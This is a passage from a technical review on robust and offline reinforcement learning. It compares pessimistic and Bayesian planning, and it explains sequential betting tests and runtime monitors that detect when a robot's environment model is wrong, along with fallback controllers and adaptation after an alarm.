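The penalty $\Gamma$ is large where data are scarce. OLRM adds a similar bonus to encourage exploration, but such a bonus doesn't help an agent that can't collect new data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the key advantage of pessimism is that the data need not cover all states and actions evenly. However, the policy avoids poorly covered actions even when they are the best ones.

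Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, question whether pessimism should be the default. Their method, NEUBAY, keeps a probability distribution over models that fit the data and maximizes the average return over them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{m\sim \Pr(m\mid\text{data})}\bigl[J(\pi,m)\bigr],$$

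where $J(\pi,m)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. The policy may use everything the agent has seen since deployment, so it can learn after training which model it is in.

They illustrate this with two slot machines. The agent will get a hundred plays, and its data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine. A Bayesian agent briefly tries the second and then settles on whichever seems better. For simplicity, suppose the second machine pays either always or never, so one play reveals which. Compared with always playing the first machine, trying the second loses half a point on average if it never pays and gains 50 points on average if it always does.

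In realistic tasks, NEUBAY approximates the distribution with 100 neural networks trained on the same data. It picks one network, simulates the policy in it, and stops when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. These simulated runs often last 64 to 512 steps, while most methods stop after a few. After $H$ steps the algorithm relies on its own value estimate, which tends to be too high, but discounting multiplies that estimate by $\gamma^H$, so longer runs give it less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. When Ni and colleagues shortened the runs with a stricter stopping rule, scores fell almost to zero on many datasets.

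They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robots. The average scores were:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (handling objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best average on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. But a conservative method does better overall on all four benchmarks, and by a wide margin on AntMaze. Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY competitive, which is fair for locomotion but somewhat overstates its results on the other tasks.

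NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets recorded from poor policies, and on 5 of 7 recorded from middling policies that had tried a reasonable variety of actions. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 middling datasets with little variety. This fits the slot machine example, because an agent whose data show only bad behaviour has a lot to gain from trying something else, while one with decent but narrow data has more to lose.

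Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else, which gives the cleanest measurement here of how pessimism affects performance. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty made no real difference (80.4 against 80.1), but the largest lowered the score to 57.4. On the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored at all, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Yet on one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty size differed from task to task, so neither including a penalty nor omitting it is a safe default.

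These scores leave out much that matters for safety, because they are averages and a fall in a simulator damages nothing. On one walking dataset, NEUBAY scored 106.4 and the best earlier method 95.5, but their standard deviations were 23.0 and 0.4. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing the policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but is the kind of trial a safety-critical project can't risk. They advise that designers can bring the penalties back in safety-critical domains.

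Later papers differ on whether to use pessimism. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (May 2026) also avoids it, on the grounds that agents generalize better when they cover more states and actions. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (June 2026) again combines pessimism with a Bayesian distribution over models, but makes the degree of pessimism adjustable.

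### What defenders of caution reply

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) rejects the claim that worst-case methods are inherently conservative. On this view, choosing an uncertainty set means choosing a point on a trade-off curve between performance and robustness, much like Xu and Mannor's. The designer should draw the curve first and then use it to pick the size of the set. The curve also shows which problems require giving up a lot of performance for robustness. This is a good answer to complaints about badly chosen sets, but even on this view robustness reduces performance, and somebody has to decide how much of that loss to accept.

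Another reply is that nominal planning also has a drawback, which more computing doesn't remove. In Wang and Atia's tests, the nominal planner chose the risky action in two of the three models however long it ran, because it was converging on the best action for the nominal model rather than for the worst case.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid world much like the two-route example, with a short path to the target that passes close to obstacles and a longer one that stays clear of them. The penalty is 0.1 for each ordinary step and 1 for hitting an obstacle, which also sends the agent back to the start. Every move succeeds in training. A method that planned only for the training environment learned the short path, which can break the safety limit when the floor is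 slippery. The paper's robust method learned the long one. If the floor never becomes slippery, the only loss is 0.1 for each extra step. However, the theorem for the algorithm allows a shortfall that grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so an oversized set can also reduce performance here.

The strongest reply concerns failures that can't be undone. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 rounds ahead of it and a failure on the fast route destroys it. With a failure chance of 0.05, a robot that always took the fast route would make about 20 trips on average and earn 169, while the cautious route earns 500. The nominal planner therefore takes the cautious route for 89 rounds and the fast one for the last 11, when a failure would forfeit few remaining rounds, for an expected total of 518. The robust planner stays on the cautious route throughout. On average, it earns 18 less than the nominal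 planner over the whole run if the nominal model is correct, and 52 more if the failure chance is really 0.3.

When the nominal model includes the danger, nominal and robust plans are nearly the same. They differ when the nominal model gives the danger a negligible probability. With a nominal failure chance of 0.001, the nominal planner takes the fast route every time, for an expected return of 949. The robust planner's caution lowers the expected return by 449 if that estimate is right and raises it by 497 if the true chance is 0.3, so the choice again depends on whether the nominal model is more likely right than wrong.

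## Whether a wrong model can be noticed before it does harm

The delivery robot in the last section chose its route according to how much its planner relied on the nominal model. It could instead start on the fast route, record its failures and switch routes if they become too frequent. Whether that is wise depends on how many failures it takes to detect a wrong model, and on whether that many failures would be acceptable.

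### One transition or many

A single observation can refute a model that only lists what is possible. In Justified Speculative Control, for example, one unexpected gap between the cars is enough. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to models with probabilities. Its monitor raises an alarm as soon as the environment reaches a state that has probability zero under every distribution in the model.

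Most errors in a model's probabilities never produce an outcome with zero probability under the model. If the nominal chance of failure is 0.05 per trip, the robot should expect about one failure in twenty trips, so a single failure is weak evidence against the model. Stronger evidence requires a series of trips with more failures than the model predicts.

A single failure is stronger evidence against a model that gives failure a lower probability. If the true probability is 0.3, failures are six times as common as predicted by a model that puts it at 0.05, and 300 times as common as predicted by one that puts it at 0.001. A model that gives failure a very low probability is therefore almost as easy to refute as one that rules it out.

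### A betting test for the fast route

Sequential tests weigh the evidence after every observation, often by betting against the model. The robot starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each trip on the fast route, it multiplies this wealth by the probability of the result if the failure chance is 0.3, divided by the probability if the failure chance is the nominal 0.05. A failure multiplies the wealth by $0.3/0.05=6$, and a success by $0.7/0.95\approx0.737$. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100.

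If the nominal model is correct, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is $0.05\times6+0.95\times0.737=1$. Suppose the robot stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 100. Its average wealth is still 1 after any number of trips. If $p$ is the chance that it has reached 100 by then, the average is at least $100p$, so $p$, the chance of a false alarm, is at most 1%. This is a case of Ville's inequality (1939). In this example the true chance is only about 0.55%, because the wealth usually jumps past 100 instead of landing on it.

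The bound holds however long the robot runs and however often it checks the result. If the robot instead repeated an ordinary significance test at the 1% level after every trip, it would eventually reject a correct model.

Now suppose the true chance of failure is 0.3. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by $0.3\ln6+0.7\ln0.737\approx0.324$ per trip, so the detection delay is about

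$$\frac{\ln 100}{0.324}\approx 14\ \text{trips}.$$

(The exact average is about two trips longer, again because the wealth overshoots.) The fast route gives a reward of 10, or −20 on a failure, so it averages only 1 per trip at this failure chance, while the cautious route always gives 5. Until the alarm, the robot therefore gets 4 less per trip than it would on the cautious route, or about 57 less in total. When the nominal model is correct, the fast route averages 3.5 more per trip than the cautious one, so about 16 fast trips under a correct model make up for the loss.

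Larger errors cost more per trip but come to light sooner, and the two effects nearly cancel:

| True chance of failure | Value of the fast route | Delay (trips) | Loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 14 | 57 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 6 | 62 |

At failure chances below about 0.146, the wealth shrinks on average and the test will probably never raise an alarm. That does no harm here, because the fast route is still better up to a failure chance of 1/6.

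Without the monitor, the robot should take the fast route only if the nominal model has more than a 53% chance of being right, assuming that the failure chance is 0.3 if the model is wrong. With the monitor, and a switch to the cautious route after an alarm, a 14% chance is enough over 100 trips, and 2% is enough over 1,000. The robust planner's caution is therefore hard to justify in this example, provided that failures only reduce reward.

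### When the model goes wrong later

This test suits a model that was wrong from the start. If the model is correct at first, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.2 per trip, and after 100 trips the wealth is around two billionths. If the road then ices over, the robot needs about 62 trips to get back to a wealth of 1 and another 14 to reach the alarm. OLRM's check has a similar weakness, because a long harmless period raises the threshold that later failures have to exceed.

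The usual remedy, which statisticians call a CUSUM test, is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. In the robot's case, resetting keeps the delay close to 14 trips no matter when the ice appears. A related method starts a new bet at every step and adds up the wealth from all the bets. *E-detectors* (2022) puts both methods into one framework that covers many kinds of data.

Resetting weakens the guarantee against false alarms, because each restart gives the test another chance to raise one. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) therefore measures such tests by their average run length, the average time before a false alarm. With the alarm set at 100, theory guarantees an average of at least 100 trips, and the actual figure for this robot is about 1,000. A designer who still wants a fixed limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm has to accept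 slower detection. *E-detectors* explains that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change happens.

The robot also had an unrealistic advantage because it knew the failure chance could only change to 0.3. A monitor usually has to learn how the environment has changed, which takes more data. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) addresses a case with even less prior information, in which the designer does not specify separate families of distributions for before and after the change.

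### When the first failure is fatal

The example so far assumes that the robot survives its failures. Suppose instead that one failure destroys it. If the true chance of failure on each trip is 0.3, the probability that the robot is destroyed within 14 trips is $1-0.7^{14}$, which is over 99%. The alarm cannot come in time, because two failures raise the wealth to at most 36, which is too little to trigger the alarm, so the robot would have to fail at least three times.

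A more sensitive alarm would not save the robot, because the first failure destroys it. With a threshold of 6, the test can raise the alarm at that failure, but the limit on false alarms rises to one in six. If the nominal failure chance is 0.001, as at the end of the last section, and the true chance is 0.3, a test with resetting will reject the model after a single failure, which happens on average on the third or fourth trip.

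A monitor can give useful warning only if dangerous conditions also have harmless effects that the robot can measure. Suppose the robot reads its wheel sensors 20 times per trip, and each reading independently shows slipping with probability 0.05 on a dry road and 0.3 on ice. The same test now needs about 14 readings to raise an alarm, so the alarm usually comes during the first icy trip. If the robot has a 30% chance of a fatal fall on each icy trip, spread evenly along the route, its chance of falling before the alarm drops from nearly 100% to roughly 22%.

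That is a big improvement, but 22% is still far too high a risk for a surgical robot or a car. An early signal also helps only if somebody thought to measure it. A bridge that sags very little before it breaks gives no early warning of this kind.

Even if a monitor detects a wrong model immediately, the agent can respond safely only if it has already kept a large enough margin. For example, a car following another onto sudden ice must already be far enough behind to brake safely. Keeping that margin sacrifices some of the performance that worst-case planning would sacrifice.

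### Testing whether the uncertainty set still fits

Kurečka and colleagues argue that monitoring a single learned model is of little use, because statistical noise almost certainly makes the model at least slightly wrong. Their monitor instead tests a whole uncertainty set and raises an alarm when the observations suggest that the true probabilities lie outside it. If they do, the robust planner's guarantee may no longer hold.

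The main change from the earlier test is that a fair bet's average multiplier must now be at most 1 under every distribution in the set. The earlier argument for the limit on false alarms still holds. Suppose the set for the fast route allows any failure chance from 0 to 0.1, and the robot bets that the chance is 0.3. The member of the set closest to 0.3 is 0.1, so a failure multiplies the wealth by $0.3/0.1=3$ and a success multiplies it by $0.7/0.9\approx0.778$.

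If the true chance is 0.3, the alarm now takes about 30 trips instead of 14, and the robot loses about 120. If the set goes up to 1/6, the chance at which the two routes are equally good, the alarm takes about 85 trips. A wider set protects the planner against more errors, but errors outside the set take longer to detect.

When closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, this choice of the closest member is called the reverse information projection. Kurečka and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty set is a polytope, as interval sets are, then for every fair bet, some bet of this form does at least as well. They also prove that for every monitor with a given limit on false alarms, some betting monitor has the same limit and never raises the alarm later. Designers therefore lose nothing by considering only betting monitors, although the theorem does not specify which bets to make.

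Choosing the bets is the hard part, as the paper's example of a robot on a line of 13 cells shows. The robot tries to move left or right, and the model gives the intended move a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. The robot chooses left nine times out of ten, and the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20, which limits false alarms to 5%. The average delays were:

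| What the monitor bets on | Steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| The robot's position, with one rule for the whole line | 350 |
| How well each outcome fits the prediction | 1,200 |
| Each transition separately | 2,100 |

The monitor that treats each transition separately has to learn about the wind again in every cell. The one that scores how well outcomes fit the predictions learns faster, but it can miss errors that average out. The robot slips on 5% of its moves to the right and 45% of its moves to the left. If it chooses the two directions equally often, the average is 25%, exactly the centre of the model's range, so this monitor never detects the wind.

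Kurečka and colleagues' own design, the mixture of linear monitors, runs 300 betting rules at once and raises an alarm when their average wealth is high enough. Rules that have won more contribute more to the average, so the monitor increasingly depends on the bets that work. Its log-wealth falls behind the best single rule's by an amount that grows only logarithmically with running time.

The new monitor was compared with earlier monitors on 925 test cases in 23 simulated environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. False alarms stayed below 5% in every case where the model was correct. Detection rates were compared only on runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these, the scoring method 15.8% and the transition-by-transition method 21.5%. In the grid environments, the new monitor detected nearly twice as many errors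 when it could use the robot's position.

These are good results for detection, but they do not show that the alarms would come before any harm, because nothing in the tests caused harm. The benchmark also made position unusually informative, since the same wind blew everywhere. And some errors are hard to detect. By the paper's counts, even the monitor given the true probabilities raised no alarm in about a tenth of the runs where the model was wrong.

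### Estimating the danger directly

A monitor can also look for approaching danger without first checking whether the model is wrong. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plane landing on a runway that ground vehicles may cross. The plane's cameras show only roughly where the vehicles are. The monitor has to estimate the chance that a collision will happen within a fixed number of steps, early enough for the plane to abort the landing.

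The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen true state produces noisy observations. In Skurka and colleagues' version, each transition probability is an interval. Their monitor applies the idea of worst-case planning to warnings instead of actions. It calculates the risk under every model that fits within the intervals and reports the highest. If the true model is among them, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations and the correct probabilities.

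The intervals start almost as wide as possible and narrow as simulated runs supply data. When new data fall outside an interval, the learning rule gives less weight to the old data. The learner then looks for observation sequences where the highest and lowest possible risks are still far apart, and runs more simulations around them. On one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states.

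Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on 500 observation sequences for most benchmarks and repeated the learning ten times. In a problem with two robots that must avoid each other, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk on almost half of the sequences, usually only slightly, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. The difference was larger in a benchmark with regions the system very rarely visits. The ordinary model had hardly any data on those regions and sometimes assigned a low risk to dangerous situations, while the intervals stayed wide.

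The guarantee depends on having the right list of states. In a simulation of snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor underestimated risks when the learner lacked some of the relevant variables. Its intervals also converge to the true probabilities only with unlimited data, and the theorem gives no probability that they contain the true values with limited data. On the largest benchmarks, every method's estimates were far from those of an ideal monitor.

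Speed is less of a problem. In one benchmark, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model, but it was still fast enough for a plane on its landing approach.

This kind of monitor can prevent a first accident because it responds to the situations that lead up to one, but it can recognize only the situations its model includes. It therefore makes sense to combine the monitor with a test like Kurečka and colleagues', which can reveal that the risk estimates have become unreliable.

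### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the model is wrong but rarely identifies the correct one. Mitsch and Platzer's system responds by switching to a fail-safe controller, while Fulton and Platzer's lets the agent take any action. A designer could also switch to a robust policy, which protects the agent as long as the new conditions lie within the policy's uncertainty set.

Free exploration is the hardest of these to defend when mistakes are dangerous, because it gives the agent the most information about the new conditions but does so when the agent knows least about which actions are safe. The evidence for fallback controllers is better. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a moving cart, and hover a drone in simulation. Each agent chose both a force and how long to apply it before measuring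 again. A safety filter predicted the next state and, if the predicted angle was too large, replaced the agent's choice with a standard feedback controller that measured again after the shortest allowed interval.

The filter's predictions assumed the nominal mass. Haroon and colleagues changed the real mass by 30% in either direction and recorded how often the filter had to step in:

| System | Real mass | Ordinary training | Training on varied masses |
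|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30% lower | 30.48% of steps | 0.00% |
| Pendulum | 30% higher | 4.99% | 6.42% |
| Pole on a cart | 30% lower | 13.91% | 0.16% |
| Pole on a cart | 30% higher | 0.81% | 0.29% |

The pendulum stayed stable in all 100 test runs at the lower mass, even though the filter's predictions underestimated its speed. The cart system stayed stable too. A classical method that chose its measuring times from the nominal model failed on both. A fallback can work under a wrong model, probably because frequent measurements let it correct its errors before they grow.

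The last column supports preparing in advance. Training on many different masses almost removed the need for the filter when the mass was low. It reduced performance very little at the nominal mass, where the pendulum agent waited an average of 0.389 seconds between measurements instead of 0.396, but it did not help the pendulum at the higher mass.

The fallback's theoretical guarantee applies only to a linear approximation with the nominal mass, and for a more complex three-dimensional drone it did not hold even under those conditions. The trained drone never triggered the filter in the tests, so the tests do not show whether the fallback would have saved it.

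Another option is to learn the new dynamics after the alarm. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) compares how three controllers responded to an abrupt change in a simulated system. A controller with the old model kept missing its target by a steady amount, and a robust controller stayed within its limits but remained conservative. The third controller updated its model when its predictions failed and got back on target.

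*RoboAda* (2026) reports similar success with robot policies whose control commands suddenly have a weaker, shifted or delayed effect. The camera image doesn't show such a change beforehand, but the robot's motion reveals it within a few short blocks of actions. On one set of disturbances, adaptation raised the score from 29.2% to 77.9%, while a version given the exact change reached 82.9%. The robot still acts badly during those first few blocks, so the method relies on those mistakes not causing serious harm.

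Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* that an agent does not necessarily do better if it knows at once that conditions have changed. They trained driving policies in fast learned models of a car, then tested them in a detailed simulator on a 2.8-kilometre track with seven ice patches. Some policies received the true surface, asphalt or ice, at every step, which is equivalent to having a monitor with no delay and no false alarms.

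The labels did not help. With one learned model, policies with labels covered 28.8% of the track on average before losing control, while policies without them covered 83.4%. With another model, the figures were 53.5% and 58.7%, a difference that could be chance over ten runs. Gu and colleagues suggest that the learned models of ice were inaccurate and the labels led the policies to rely on behaviour that worked only in those models. Without labels, the policies had to respond to the car's measured sideways motion and rotation, which made them more cautious.

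Practice on ice did help. With the first learned model, it raised the distance covered by policies without labels from 40.4% to 83.4%. The study covers only one track, but it illustrates that even perfect detection doesn't help an agent that responds badly, a point that research on detection can easily miss. In *RoboAda*, by contrast, the version that knew the exact change could correct for it directly, and it performed best.

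### When to trust the model again

Justified Speculative Control trusts its model again after one good transition, and OLRM never does. A gradual change of control avoids such all-or-nothing decisions. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use one for a four-legged robot with an arm. After each step, the robot calculates the probability $\rho$ that its latest movement came from unusual conditions, such as a push. It then plans with a mixture of two models:

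$$f=(1-\rho)\,f_{\text{learned}}+\rho\,f_{\text{conservative}}.$$

The conservative model assumes the body stays in place, and its objective moves the arm towards a safe posture. The robot's existing walking policy keeps it upright.

To calculate $\rho$, the probability that conditions are unusual, the robot compares its prediction error with a narrow bell curve for normal conditions and a wide one for unusual conditions. Suppose the wide curve has five times the spread and unusual conditions have a prior probability of 10%. An error of one normal standard deviation then gives $\rho\approx0.03$, and an error of four gives $\rho\approx0.98$. The robot can become cautious after a single step and relax as soon as its errors are small again, but nothing limits how often it makes these changes by mistake.

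In simulation, Zhang and colleagues pushed the robot with a force of 100 newtons in three directions. Each time, $\rho$ rose towards 1 and then fell back to near zero, and the arm returned to within about a centimetre of its target. On a real robot, pushes by hand moved the arm 40 to 54 centimetres off target before it recovered. The other controllers they tested did worse in simulation, but those also lacked the new learning method, so the tests don't show how much the gradual switching contributed.

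The robot also learns less from data that look unusual, which stops a brief push from spoiling its model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model update shrinks towards zero as the prediction error grows, so if a large change is permanent, the robot might remain cautious and hardly learn from the new conditions.

A system that switches back too readily can keep alternating between controllers. In *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026), a humanoid robot switches to a more robust controller when someone pushes it. It changes controllers only if the difference in their scores exceeds a threshold, which prevents it from switching back and forth when the scores are close.

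A more basic difficulty is that the delivery robot gets no more evidence about the fast route once it moves to the cautious one. To find out whether the ice has melted, it has to make occasional test trips on the fast route. It can reverse the earlier bet, so that a success multiplies its wealth by 1.357 and a failure divides it by 6. If the failure chance is back to 0.05, the wealth takes about 23 test trips to reach 100. If one trip in ten is a test, that takes about 230 trips, compared with 14 for the original alarm.

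While the ice lasts, each test trip costs an average of 4, which a delivery company can probably afford. But if a failure would destroy the robot, it almost certainly wouldn't survive 23 test trips on ice, so it should stay on the cautious route until it has evidence from another source, such as a thermometer beside the road.
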